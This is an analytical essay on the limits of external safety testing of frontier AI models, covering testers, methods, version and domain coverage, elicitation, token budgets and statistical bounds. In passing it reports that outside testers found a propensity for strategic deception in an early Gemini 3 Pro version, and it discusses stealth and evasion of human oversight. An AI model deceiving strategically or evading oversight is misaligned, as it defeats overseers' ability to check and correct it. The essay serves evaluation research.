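# Gaps in external safety testing of frontier AI models

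## What external safety testing is and what it is used to argue

External safety testing is the testing of an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour by people who do not work for the company that built it. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers also test these models themselves, and they usually summarise both sets of results in a document called a system card or model card, which they publish with the model. Outside testing influences public debate about whether a model is fit for release a good deal. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

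In its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google wrote that it had chosen outside testers for their expertise in areas "such as autonomous systems, societal, cyber, and CBRN risks". CBRN risks are those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each of these areas is a risk domain, a kind of severe harm that testers examine separately from the others.

Google's further details show that the outside testing was limited, though a reader could easily take that sentence to mean that outsiders had looked for every serious danger in the model and found nothing to prevent its release. The outsiders tested an early checkpoint of Gemini 2.5 Pro (a version saved during training), not the version that Google put on general release. Nobody outside had tested the cheaper Flash models when Google wrote the report. The group that looked at autonomous systems concentrated on deception,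 scheming and sabotage. The group that looked at radiological and nuclear risks graded the model's answers but did not measure how much those answers would help someone.

The testers also had black-box access, meaning they could send the model inputs and read its outputs but not inspect its internal workings. For an earlier model, Google reported in *Gemini* (2023) that such access excluded the model before its later training, the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the training data.

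From the outside tests alone, a reader can conclude nothing about the final version, the Flash models, dangers that nobody listed, or the parts of each domain that the testers did not reach. Google's own staff ran many tests that may well support a conclusion, but a reader who relies on them is trusting Google's evidence rather than the outside testers'.

Other developers use similar words for quite different amounts of testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company gave third-party evaluators an early snapshot of the model to test whether it refuses the requests it should. This tests a safeguard and gives little information about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes independent external testing for CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation in separate passages,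 so readers can at least consider each domain separately.

### Who does the testing

Government institutes, non-profits and specialist firms all do external safety testing. The best documented government body is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the name change, lists the institute's priorities as chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on individuals and society, systems that act autonomously, and the strength of developers' safeguards. To judge which abilities matter, testers need to know in detail how an attacker would proceed. That information is often too sensitive to leave government, which gives state bodies an advantage over most private testers.

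The non-profits tend to have a narrower focus. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has built its own sets of tasks to measure how well models carry out AI research and other long pieces of work without supervision. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of developers' safety practices, lists METR and Apollo as outside testers in these areas. Among the firms, Pattern Labs is listed in the institute's November 2025 edition as an outside assessor of cyber abilities, including attacks on simulated networks and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Panoplia Laboratories has run a biology trial in a physical laboratory. Accenture, a consulting firm, has recently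 agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic.

Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do external safety testing. Because there are so few testers and each has its own speciality, a developer's choice of testers largely determines which dangers they look for. Readers cannot always find out which testers a developer chose. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) mostly calls its testers "third party evaluator(s)", which leaves unclear even whether one group or several tested a given domain.

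### What testers do

The most common method is probably the structured evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some tasks are questions. For open-ended questions, UK AISI has experts write a marking scheme, uses a language model to grade the answers against it, and calibrates that automatic grader against human ones. Other tasks require action. Testers connect the model to software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps, and they set it a goal, such as finding a piece of text hidden on a target computer (a "capture the flag" challenge in computer security). Such tests are easy to repeat and can cover many topics, but they resemble real use rather poorly, and the institute warns against making strong claims from automated results alone.

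Red teaming is more open-ended. Experts try to get harmful help from the model, either by following a scenario with defined steps or by starting from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and seeing how far the model takes them. For the chemical and biological part of the *Gemini 2.5* testing, specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played malign actors with a mission, a deadline and limited resources. They got what help they could from the model and assembled it into a plan, which was then graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. Unlike a quiz score, an exercise like this can show why a plan would fail in practice. However, UK AISI notes that red teams usually cover fewer areas and try each scenario only once.

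Neither method directly shows whether a person would get further with the model than without it. That difference is called uplift, and the comparison is with whatever else the person could use, typically a web search. To measure it, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, set both the same task, and compare the results. The Panoplia trial randomly assigned novices to such groups and had them do laboratory work that stood in for part of a biological threat. Participants had access to several language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google later cited the preliminary results in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that the trial had not included. Such trials are slow and need careful design, so nobody can run one for every danger.

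Outsiders can also contribute without touching the model at all, by reviewing the developer's own evidence. Developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with supporting evidence, that the risk of harm from a system stays within an acceptable bound. Google DeepMind published one to argue that its models lacked the ability to scheme. In Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*,

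 seven outside reviewers worked through that argument using Assurance 2.0, a framework for checking such cases, and raised new concerns that materially affected how much the safety case could claim to cover. A review like this can catch a bad inference that no amount of testing would expose. It cannot reveal an ability that the developer's own tests missed.

All of these methods can test either a capability, meaning what a model can do when pushed, or a propensity, meaning what it tends to do unasked. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro in-house for both in its work on manipulation. To study propensity, staff had a second chatbot play a user with a decision to make, and counted how often Gemini used manipulative techniques, including when its only instruction was to help. To study capability, they recruited 610 people online. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, others read flashcards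 with common arguments, and the researchers compared how much opinions and behaviour changed. Google found that the new model used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not measurably better at changing minds, so a tester could not have inferred one result from the other.

### What outside testing is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts outside work by its purpose. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions:

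- Confirmation. Outsiders check how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They may rerun selected tests, examine whether a test measures what the developer claims (a quiz on pathogens may only measure general microbiology), or review the whole chain of reasoning.
- Robustness. Outsiders examine the same safety claims by methods of their own choosing, or attack the model's safeguards as a malicious user would.
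- Supplementation. Outsiders lend the developer expertise or extra hands, for instance by designing a test in a field where it has no specialists.

These give a reader very different grounds for confidence. Confirmation stays within the developer's framework, so reviewers may have nothing to confirm about a danger the developer never thought to test for. Robustness work comes closest to what most people probably imagine when they hear that outsiders tested a model. The Forum describes supplementation as less about evaluating safety claims than about building assessments for the developer to use. For example, a third party helped develop the challenges for Google's cyber tests, but Google ran the model on them and judged the results, so this was not external testing in the sense defined above.

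The Forum describes third-party assessment as a complement to internal processes, and suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous level of ability. UK AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluators to certify that a system is safe.

### The argument for release

Interpreting a test result requires a decision about what result would be too dangerous. Developers make this decision by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that they have said will trigger stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives the example of a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy CBRN weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to identifying such levels, detecting when a model reaches them and preparing safeguards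 in advance. It provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate".

In its Gemini 3 Pro assessment, Google compared external testers' findings with its own, judged them consistent, and considered them when deciding whether the model had reached a threshold. It allowed a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and its understanding of the threats. It concluded that the model had reached none of the thresholds and judged it acceptable to deploy.

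That is a reasonable way to proceed, but a good deal has to be true before outside testing can support a release. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Outsiders tested the released model in every domain where severe harm is plausible.
2. The tests were deep enough to reveal a dangerous capability if the model had one.
3. The testers had the access, time and freedom they needed.
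4. Other evidence puts a bound on whatever the outsiders did not test.
5. The remaining uncertainty is acceptable, given the safeguards.

Each premise can fail even if the others hold. External testers might run long, demanding tests in every domain, but on a checkpoint that differs from the model released to the public. They might have the right model and ample time, but use only factual questions that would never expose a dangerous practical skill. A thorough test loses much of its value to the public if the developer can decide which findings are published. Even if testers cover every domain, they will leave parts of each untested, and there may be no other evidence about those parts. Finally, the safeguards could be too weak for the remaining risk, even if the evidence is as good as current methods allow.

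If a premise fails, the case for releasing the model has to rest on something other than the fact that outsiders tested it, though the failure does not show that the model is dangerous.

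## Which models and risk domains outsiders have tested

The first premise of the argument for release is that outsiders have fully tested the model. This premise can fail because no outsider tested the model, because the developer released a different version from the one outsiders tested, or because outsiders skipped a risk domain, such as chemical weapons.

Each of these gaps needs different evidence to fill it. For a model that no outsider tested, a reader needs some reason to think that a related model that was tested is at least as dangerous. For a changed version, the reader needs to know what the later training did, which the developer can usually find out with fairly little effort. A missing domain is harder to make up for. A model's weak results on cyber attacks are almost no evidence about whether it could help with nerve agents, so unless outsiders tested a closely related model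 for the same danger, the reader has only the developer's own evidence.

When a developer does not mention outside testing of a model, readers cannot tell whether there was none or whether there was a good deal that the developer chose not to describe. This is harder to interpret than an explicit statement that nobody outside tested the model. According to the timeline in *Open Letter Background Information*, compiled by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published on 16 April 2025, did not mention external testing. Twelve days later, Google updated the card to mention "third party external testers", without naming them.

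### What developers and testers have published

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it uses third-party assessments to confirm or add evidence for its claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations" and to guard against blind spots. Some of its testers publish under their own names. The UK's AISI ran cyber evaluations on GPT-5.5 and described it as one of the strongest models it had tested.

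OpenAI also worked with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to look for security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. This work tested whether an attacker could exploit the product, so it gives little information about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a hospital's network.

In the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI described its assessment of dual-use capabilities (those with both harmless and harmful applications) in CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The outside evaluators were there to test refusals, so we cannot conclude that they measured the model's abilities in those three domains. In the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which covers an older model, xAI mentioned third-party cyber testing and said it did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities.

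The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. It also found that neither Anthropic nor anyone outside the company had evaluated the model for chemical risk, because Anthropic gave priority to biology. Google's outside testers did cover chemistry for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they tested a version that Google later replaced.

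The table below compares eight releases from four developers. It is only a sample, so a model's absence doesn't mean outsiders did not test it. "Not done" means the developer or a reviewer reports that no such testing took place. "Not stated" means the developer described the testing but left out that detail. A dash means no claim is made either way.

| Model | What outsiders tested | Testers named? | Version and timing | Source |
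|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation | — | — | Google |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber | Yes, UK AISI | — | AISI |
| Grok 4.20 (2026) | Refusal of harmful requests | — | Early snapshot | xAI |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | CBRN, cyber, extremism and democratic harms, sabotage of AI research, deception | Not stated | "Similar earlier version"; findings informed Google's threshold decision | Google |
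| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Chemical: not done; other domains: — | SecureBio, as co-developer of virology tasks | Anthropic's final rounds used the released version | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Cyber | — | — | xAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Autonomous systems, cyber, CBRN, radicalisation and democratic harms | Not stated | Preview 05-06; final version: not done | *Gemini 2.5* |
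| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Not done when Google wrote its report | No testers | No version | *Gemini 2.5* |

Cyber is the most common domain in the table. Radiological and nuclear risks, which are easy to overlook under the label "CBRN", appear mainly in Google's record.

Leaving testers unnamed makes it harder to find out what they covered and to trust the results. A journalist or regulator can ask a named tester which version of a model it had and what it was unable to try. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued, in discussing Gemini 3 Pro, that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts at release, even if their full reports needed longer. Google seems to withhold names consistently, since it also mentions outside red-teamers for its Gemini app without naming them, according to the AI Agent Index, an independent database of AI agents. Some groups may prefer to stay anonymous,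 particularly if they work on weapons, but that is unlikely to be true of every tester in every domain.

### Google's record

Google has documented its gaps in external testing more openly than most developers, so its record is the clearest case to examine. Developers with less detailed reports might have the same gaps or larger ones.

In *Gemini 2.5*, Google said its external testing programme uses a heuristic of reviewing "the most capable Gemini models, with the largest capability jumps". This excluded the Flash models in the report (2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite).

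Gemini 2.5 Flash was cheaper and weaker than Pro but still capable. It accepted the same million tokens of input, could reason at length before answering and could use tools. Google trains its smaller models to reproduce the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation, so they gain some of the larger models' abilities. In Google's own tests of hacking skills, the 2.5 models did significantly better than the 2.0 models at every level of difficulty.

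Flash models have since made up much of what Google releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for six Flash and Flash-Lite language models, dated between March and early September 2026. It lists no card for a new Pro model between Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September. The list gives only dates, so it doesn't show whether Google still follows its 2025 heuristic. If Google does, most of its releases over those months would have been poor candidates for outside testing.

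The published test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from different versions of the model. Google ran its own tests of stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) on the preview dated 25 March, while the outside testers had the preview dated 6 May. The company's overall conclusion, that the model reached none of Google's thresholds, covers versions up to 17 June. These results appear side by side in one report, so a reader could easily assume that they all describe the same version.

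Google sensibly gave outsiders an early version of the model so that their findings would come soon enough to show where it needed mitigations. But Google's outside testers did not also test the finished model, which would have served the separate purpose of checking it.

Outsiders tested a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google argued that the differences from the final version did not matter, because its general capability tests, which cover areas such as coding, reasoning and languages, had found no material change between the two. This argument follows Google's standing rule, which is to do a full risk assessment for the first release of a new frontier model and another for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

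Google's own testing helps close the gap more in some domains than in others. Google reported results for the final version on cyber challenges, AI research tasks, manipulation, and multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. For its other CBRN tests, it ran the full set on the earlier version and only limited checks on the final one. It ran the stealth and situational awareness tests only on the earlier version.

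The outside testers' most worrying findings were about deception. They reported that the earlier version had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation. No outsider checked whether the released model had the same propensity, and a general capability test is not designed to measure it.

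According to Google's summary of its results, quoted in Mowshowitz's post *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, approaches three capability levels. These concern help with high-impact cyber attacks, help with biological weapons, and stealth and situational awareness that might let the model evade human oversight. Google's safety report has sections on external testing for cybersecurity and CBRN, but none in the threshold assessment under "Loss of Control", where stealth belongs. This is weak evidence that outsiders did not test stealth, since Google might describe such work elsewhere. Still, an outside result on stealth is the first thing to look for before relying on external testing of Argon.

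### What counts as "before release"

Whether outsiders tested a model before release depends on what counts as its release. The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, then as a preview, before Google made it generally available. According to PauseAI's timeline, Google's head of product for Gemini said in early April 2025 that the company had not published a model card because it considered the model experimental. PauseAI describes the 16 April preview as essentially the same model.

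Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, although Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish its models' capabilities and be transparent about its risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that the model had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google did not answer direct questions about whether the UK institute had taken part, which left it unclear whether the institute had tested the model before its release, afterwards or not at all.

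The card drew further criticism when it appeared because it was late and was missing results. Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune this suggested that Google had released the model before finishing its safety testing and still had not finished. He said Google might instead have completed the testing but now be withholding results until a model reached all its users.

Google's later technical report gives his first suggestion some support. Outsiders spent "a number of weeks" testing the 6 May preview, and by that date the public had already had an earlier preview for about three weeks. So at least some of the external testing happened after the public could use the model, but before its general release. Google also mentioned outside testing of "early versions", so some may have happened earlier. It is still unclear when the UK institute had access. The timing matters because a test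 that starts after launch can lead to fixes, or to better safeguards on the next model, but cannot inform the decision to launch.

Staged releases make the question even harder to answer. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a group of trusted cyber defenders, with paying customers to follow. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google said it was "actively engaged" in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access while it widened availability. This could work well, because findings might still affect how far the rollout goes. It would help to know which domains the government tested and whether any finding could have stopped the next stage.

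### How a company's framework sets the list of domains

Outside testers rarely have full freedom to choose what they test. Google asked its testers to develop their own methods, but within "a particular domain area". The developer's safety framework, the document that sets out its capability thresholds, largely determines those areas.

Google DeepMind has changed its framework several times since publishing the first version in May 2024. When the company tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the framework covered CBRN, cybersecurity, AI research and deceptive alignment (a model's ability to work covertly against human control). The third version, published in September 2025, covered harmful manipulation and treated misalignment as an exploratory area.

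Revising a safety framework can change a model's test result as well as the list of risk domains. Under Google's older framework, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the early warning for CBRN, an alert that Google sets below the threshold itself. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did not trigger it under the revised framework. Google considers the revised framework better calibrated because it is based more on expected real-world harm than on capability in isolation. That may well be right, but if an alert helps decide which domains get a closer look, whoever sets it has considerable influence over the testing.

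In the July 2025 edition of its comparison of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute rated how fully developers report their dangerous capability tests. For AI systems that speed up AI research, it rated Google's reporting, under the heading "ML R&D", as highly detailed and OpenAI's, under "AI Self-improvement", as moderately to highly detailed. OpenAI's entry also notes an additional evaluation by METR. Four other entries for this risk read "None".

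These ratings measure what companies publish, not how sound their frameworks are. They also cannot prove that the frameworks cause the difference, because a careful company might both write a better framework and do more tests. The pattern still makes sense, because outsiders have no claim to check until a company names a risk and sets a threshold for it. Once it does, its staff have to produce a result and have a reason to ask an outsider to check it.

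Outsiders may test a model in a risk domain without testing the capability that the developer's threshold covers. Google's manipulation threshold concerns a model that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour. For Gemini 3 Pro, the outside testers in that domain sent about 75,000 prompts to see how readily the model produced harmful material on subjects such as extremism, which does not measure persuasion. In the AI research domain, Google's thresholds concern automating or accelerating research, but the outsiders tested whether the model could sabotage it. Google's staff measured research ability themselves, using tasks from RE-Bench, an outside benchmark, and software from METR.

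Google set thresholds for Gemini 3 Pro in four domains. Outsiders did some testing in all four, but they tested the ability that the threshold describes in perhaps two, CBRN and cyber. A table that recorded only whether each domain was "externally tested" would miss this difference.

External testing can also go beyond a developer's framework. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, outsiders examined radicalisation and harms to democracy. Google acknowledged that it had no internal evaluations of quite the same harms, and passed the findings to the relevant teams for monitoring. In chemistry, Google ran multiple-choice tests but relied on outsiders for open-ended expert assessment. Both cases suggest that outside testing may be most valuable where the developer has done the least testing itself.

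### Testing only the most capable models

There is a reasonable case for Google's heuristic. Only a few dozen organisations do external safety testing, and some of Google's testers worked on a single model full-time. Experts in biological weapons or advanced hacking are scarcer still. If a developer has to choose, it should probably send them the model that could do the most damage. If that model is far from dangerous, a weaker one from the same family is unlikely to be more dangerous. Spreading the same experts over every Flash release might make all the tests shallow.

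However, the heuristic treats capability as a single quantity, and models improve unevenly. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges, up from 6 for the 2.5 generation, but showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. A different model could improve modestly overall but greatly in biology. A developer that ranks its models by overall improvement might never send that model to outside testers.

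Small changes between releases can also add up. Google's cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated from May to September 2026. A developer that compares each release only with the one before could release a long series of models without ever finding a jump large enough to justify outside testing. It would be better to compare each release with the last version that outsiders tested.

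A new model can also raise concern soon after reassuring tests of an earlier one. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google predicted that models developed before its next regular round of testing were unlikely to reach its thresholds, except in cyber. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose card is dated 1 August 2025, then set off the CBRN alert, and for a time Google could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold itself. Further analysis satisfied Google that it had not, so the prediction held. Outsiders had tested the family's flagship only a few months earlier, but no one would have foreseen the alert from their results.

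Price also matters, and a ranking by capability leaves it out. Google counts a cyber challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of many attempts, which is realistic because an attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a flagship model succeeds 10% of the time and an attacker can afford 10 attempts, that chance is about 65%. With a model that succeeds only 3% of the time but costs a fifth as much, the attacker can make 50 attempts for the same money, and the chance is about 78%.

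Those figures are invented, and real attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail however often it tries. Failed attempts may also alert the target. But for tasks that a small model can do occasionally, a criminal with little money might choose it over the flagship. A developer could test for this at modest cost by having outsiders run a short set of tests on its strongest cheap model, with a limit on spending instead of a fixed number of attempts.

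## How deep a test goes and what a reassuring result shows

The second premise of the argument for release is about depth, or how likely a test is to reveal a dangerous capability the model has. A developer could have outsiders test every risk domain and still learn very little if a dangerous model could get through the tests without raising concern.

High-level testing, the shallowest kind, explores a domain broadly through questions or conversation, without measuring how much the model helps someone complete a harmful task. For example, Google's testers collected graded answers on radiological and nuclear risks. Such testing is good for finding areas that need closer testing, but a reassuring result is weak evidence that the model has no problems there.

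### Levels of depth

The table lists the main kinds of test, roughly from shallowest to deepest. The times draw on estimates by UK AISI and the Frontier Model Forum, and cover running a test but not designing it.

| Kind of test | What a poor result rules out | What a strong result shows | Time and expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Probably the capability, if the questions are easier than the real task | The model has relevant knowledge | A few days, mostly automated |
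| Open-ended questions | Detailed and accurate answers to those questions | The model can explain a step without a list of options | A few days, plus experts to write and check the marking scheme |
| Expert role-play | Substantial help with the scenarios that the experts tried | The model can help a skilled person get further than a web search would | One week to several |
| Multi-step tasks with tools | Success on those tasks, with the tools and budget that testers allowed | The model can do that work by itself in a simulation | Days to about two weeks, plus building the simulation |
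| Controlled trials with people | A large uplift for people like the participants | Access to the model makes people more successful | Several weeks or more, with many participants |

Testers can learn more from a low score on a multiple-choice test than from a high one. Google calls its multiple-choice results "high-level signals" because the knowledge tested is necessary for causing harm but not sufficient. A model without that knowledge probably can't help an attacker much, but having it doesn't show that a model can. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scored lower would almost certainly lack expert-level skill, but if it scored higher, testers would need to do more work to find out whether it had that skill.

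Open-ended questions remove the list of options, which can help a model find the right answer. Unlike multiple-choice scores, they also let graders judge whether an answer is useful as well as accurate. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro's open-ended answers were mostly accurate but added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need.

In expert role-play, the tester can follow up on vague answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google divided each scenario into stages, summarized what someone could achieve at each stage with the internet alone, and asked experts to get something better from the model. The outside testers of chemical and biological risks found that the model might save technically trained users time, but that it gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them. An expert is an imperfect stand-in for a novice because the expert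 knows which answers are wrong. UK AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between models and real novices.

Multi-step tasks with tools test what the model can do alone. Testers often choose tasks that experts consider bottlenecks, meaning steps that most attackers can't complete without help. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the experts may pick the wrong step. For example, a model that fails to devise new biological threats might still help with another part of the work. An attacker might also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out, even though testers had found neither capable enough when tested separately.

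Controlled trials come closest to measuring real danger, but they easily miss moderate effects. Suppose 3 of 30 people complete a task with only the internet, and 6 of 30 complete it with the model. The model may have doubled the success rate, but the sample is too small to distinguish that from chance. Trials can also exaggerate the danger, because the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which an attacker would have to arrange. Because trials are expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for each model.

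UK AISI's pilot approach was to begin with quick automated tests and go deeper only if these gave worrying or surprising results. This saves scarce experts' time, but it means that a false negative in a quick test can end the investigation. The institute says it is still unresolved how well quick tests predict the results of deeper ones.

### Why failure proves less than success

If a model breaks into a simulated network, testers can conclude that it can break into similar networks once they have checked that it had not seen the solution in training and that they had not tuned their tools on the same task.

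Failure has many more possible explanations than success does. The model might have refused to try, misunderstood a clumsy prompt, lacked a necessary tool, run out of time, or got stuck on something irrelevant to the danger. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the simulation.

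Testers try to remove these other explanations through elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, training and effort they use to get a model's best performance. UK AISI listed five methods in its early account of its work:

- writing better prompts
- adjusting settings such as how much randomness the model uses
- fine-tuning, which is further training on the kind of task being tested
- getting around the model's safeguards
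- scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools or queries it repeatedly

The institute said it was still a long way from being able to claim that these methods brought out everything a motivated attacker could.

A model that refuses to answer scores badly whether or not it knows the answer, and an attacker may later find a way past the refusal. Developers therefore often test a version trained to refuse less. However, McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards sometimes outscore the versions without them, perhaps because the training to reduce refusals damages performance. It is safer to test both versions and take the higher score.

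The best recent measurements of elicitation concern how much computing a model may use on each attempt. Testers usually limit this by counting tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment in which the institute and Irregular, another tester of cyber abilities, set much higher limits than usual. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Tests with the lower limit would have recorded those tasks as failures.

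AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends this to other fields. On public software engineering tests, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25%. The effect on estimates of cyber ability was much larger. With 2.5 million tokens, the most capable models were estimated to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rose to 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest and most worrying tasks first.

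AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that an attacker needs no technical sophistication to benefit from a larger token budget. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved the agents' performance by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off.

A larger computing budget doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI also cites METR results suggesting that some software tasks do not benefit from very large budgets. Extra computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. A model giving advice on laboratory work can't check it this way, so I expect smaller gains there.

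A tester can check whether a budget was large enough by plotting success rate against tokens spent. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. Irregular proposes a second measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have little chance of succeeding.

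Cost does not always limit how deep a test goes. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, running 80 tasks ten times each would cost about $8,000, which is small for a frontier developer but could matter to a non-profit that tests many models.

These measurements vary only the budget. Attackers can also build better tools or fine-tune a model if they have the means, and they can keep improving their methods after the model's release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers allow for such improvements or treat results as valid for a limited time.

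### What zero successes can show

Even with good elicitation, a model that fails every attempt in a small test may still succeed occasionally. Suppose external testers run a model on a harmful task 50 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. This is the 95% upper bound, so the testers can reasonably exclude success rates above 5.8% but not those below it.

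If a capability works 1% of the time, testers who make 50 attempts have about a 60% chance of never seeing it, since 0.99^50 is about 0.605. They would need roughly 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound on the success rate after *n* attempts with no successes is about 3/*n*, so ten times as many attempts make the bound ten times lower.

A 1% success rate on a harmful task can matter because a released model gets far more use than a test can imitate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Nearly all of these are innocent, but if 10,000 were attempts at the harmful task, a 1% success rate would produce about 100 successes. The harm would depend on whether one success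 was enough to cause it or was only one step in a long plan.

The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but ten attempts at each of five tasks may be closer to five observations than to fifty. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of Google's 13 newest cyber challenges from start to finish. If we treat the challenges as a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar challenges it could solve is about 21%, no matter how many times Google ran each one.

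The bound also applies only to real tasks that resemble those in the test, and attackers will look for whatever the model does best. UK AISI found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a model's repeated failures in one area don't put a bound on its performance in others.

Jones and colleagues developed a way to get more information from a small test. They estimate the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer to each query, including queries it nearly always refuses, and convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*). They found that the highest score among *n* queries rises roughly linearly with log *n*, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a much larger number of queries.

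Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is useful for spotting a danger before it appears. However, the misuse experiments used Claude models that are now old and attackers who did not adapt to the model's responses. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, so it addresses the scale of testing but not its realism.

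### When tests become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so well on it that it can no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, or stronger models from weaker ones. Saturation undermines the main use of cheap tests, which is to rule out danger when a model scores badly. A high score on a saturated test gives testers no reassurance, though it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

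Tests of biology and chemistry had largely reached this point by 2025. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared Google's published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts' scores. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the experts answered a harder version of one test. Still, none of the six clearly showed that the model fell short of expert level.

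A test can saturate well below a perfect score. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology troubleshooting test that had one correct option per question. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked the models to identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden a real improvement. Errors in the answer key can have a similar effect, because they cap the score that even a perfect model could achieve.

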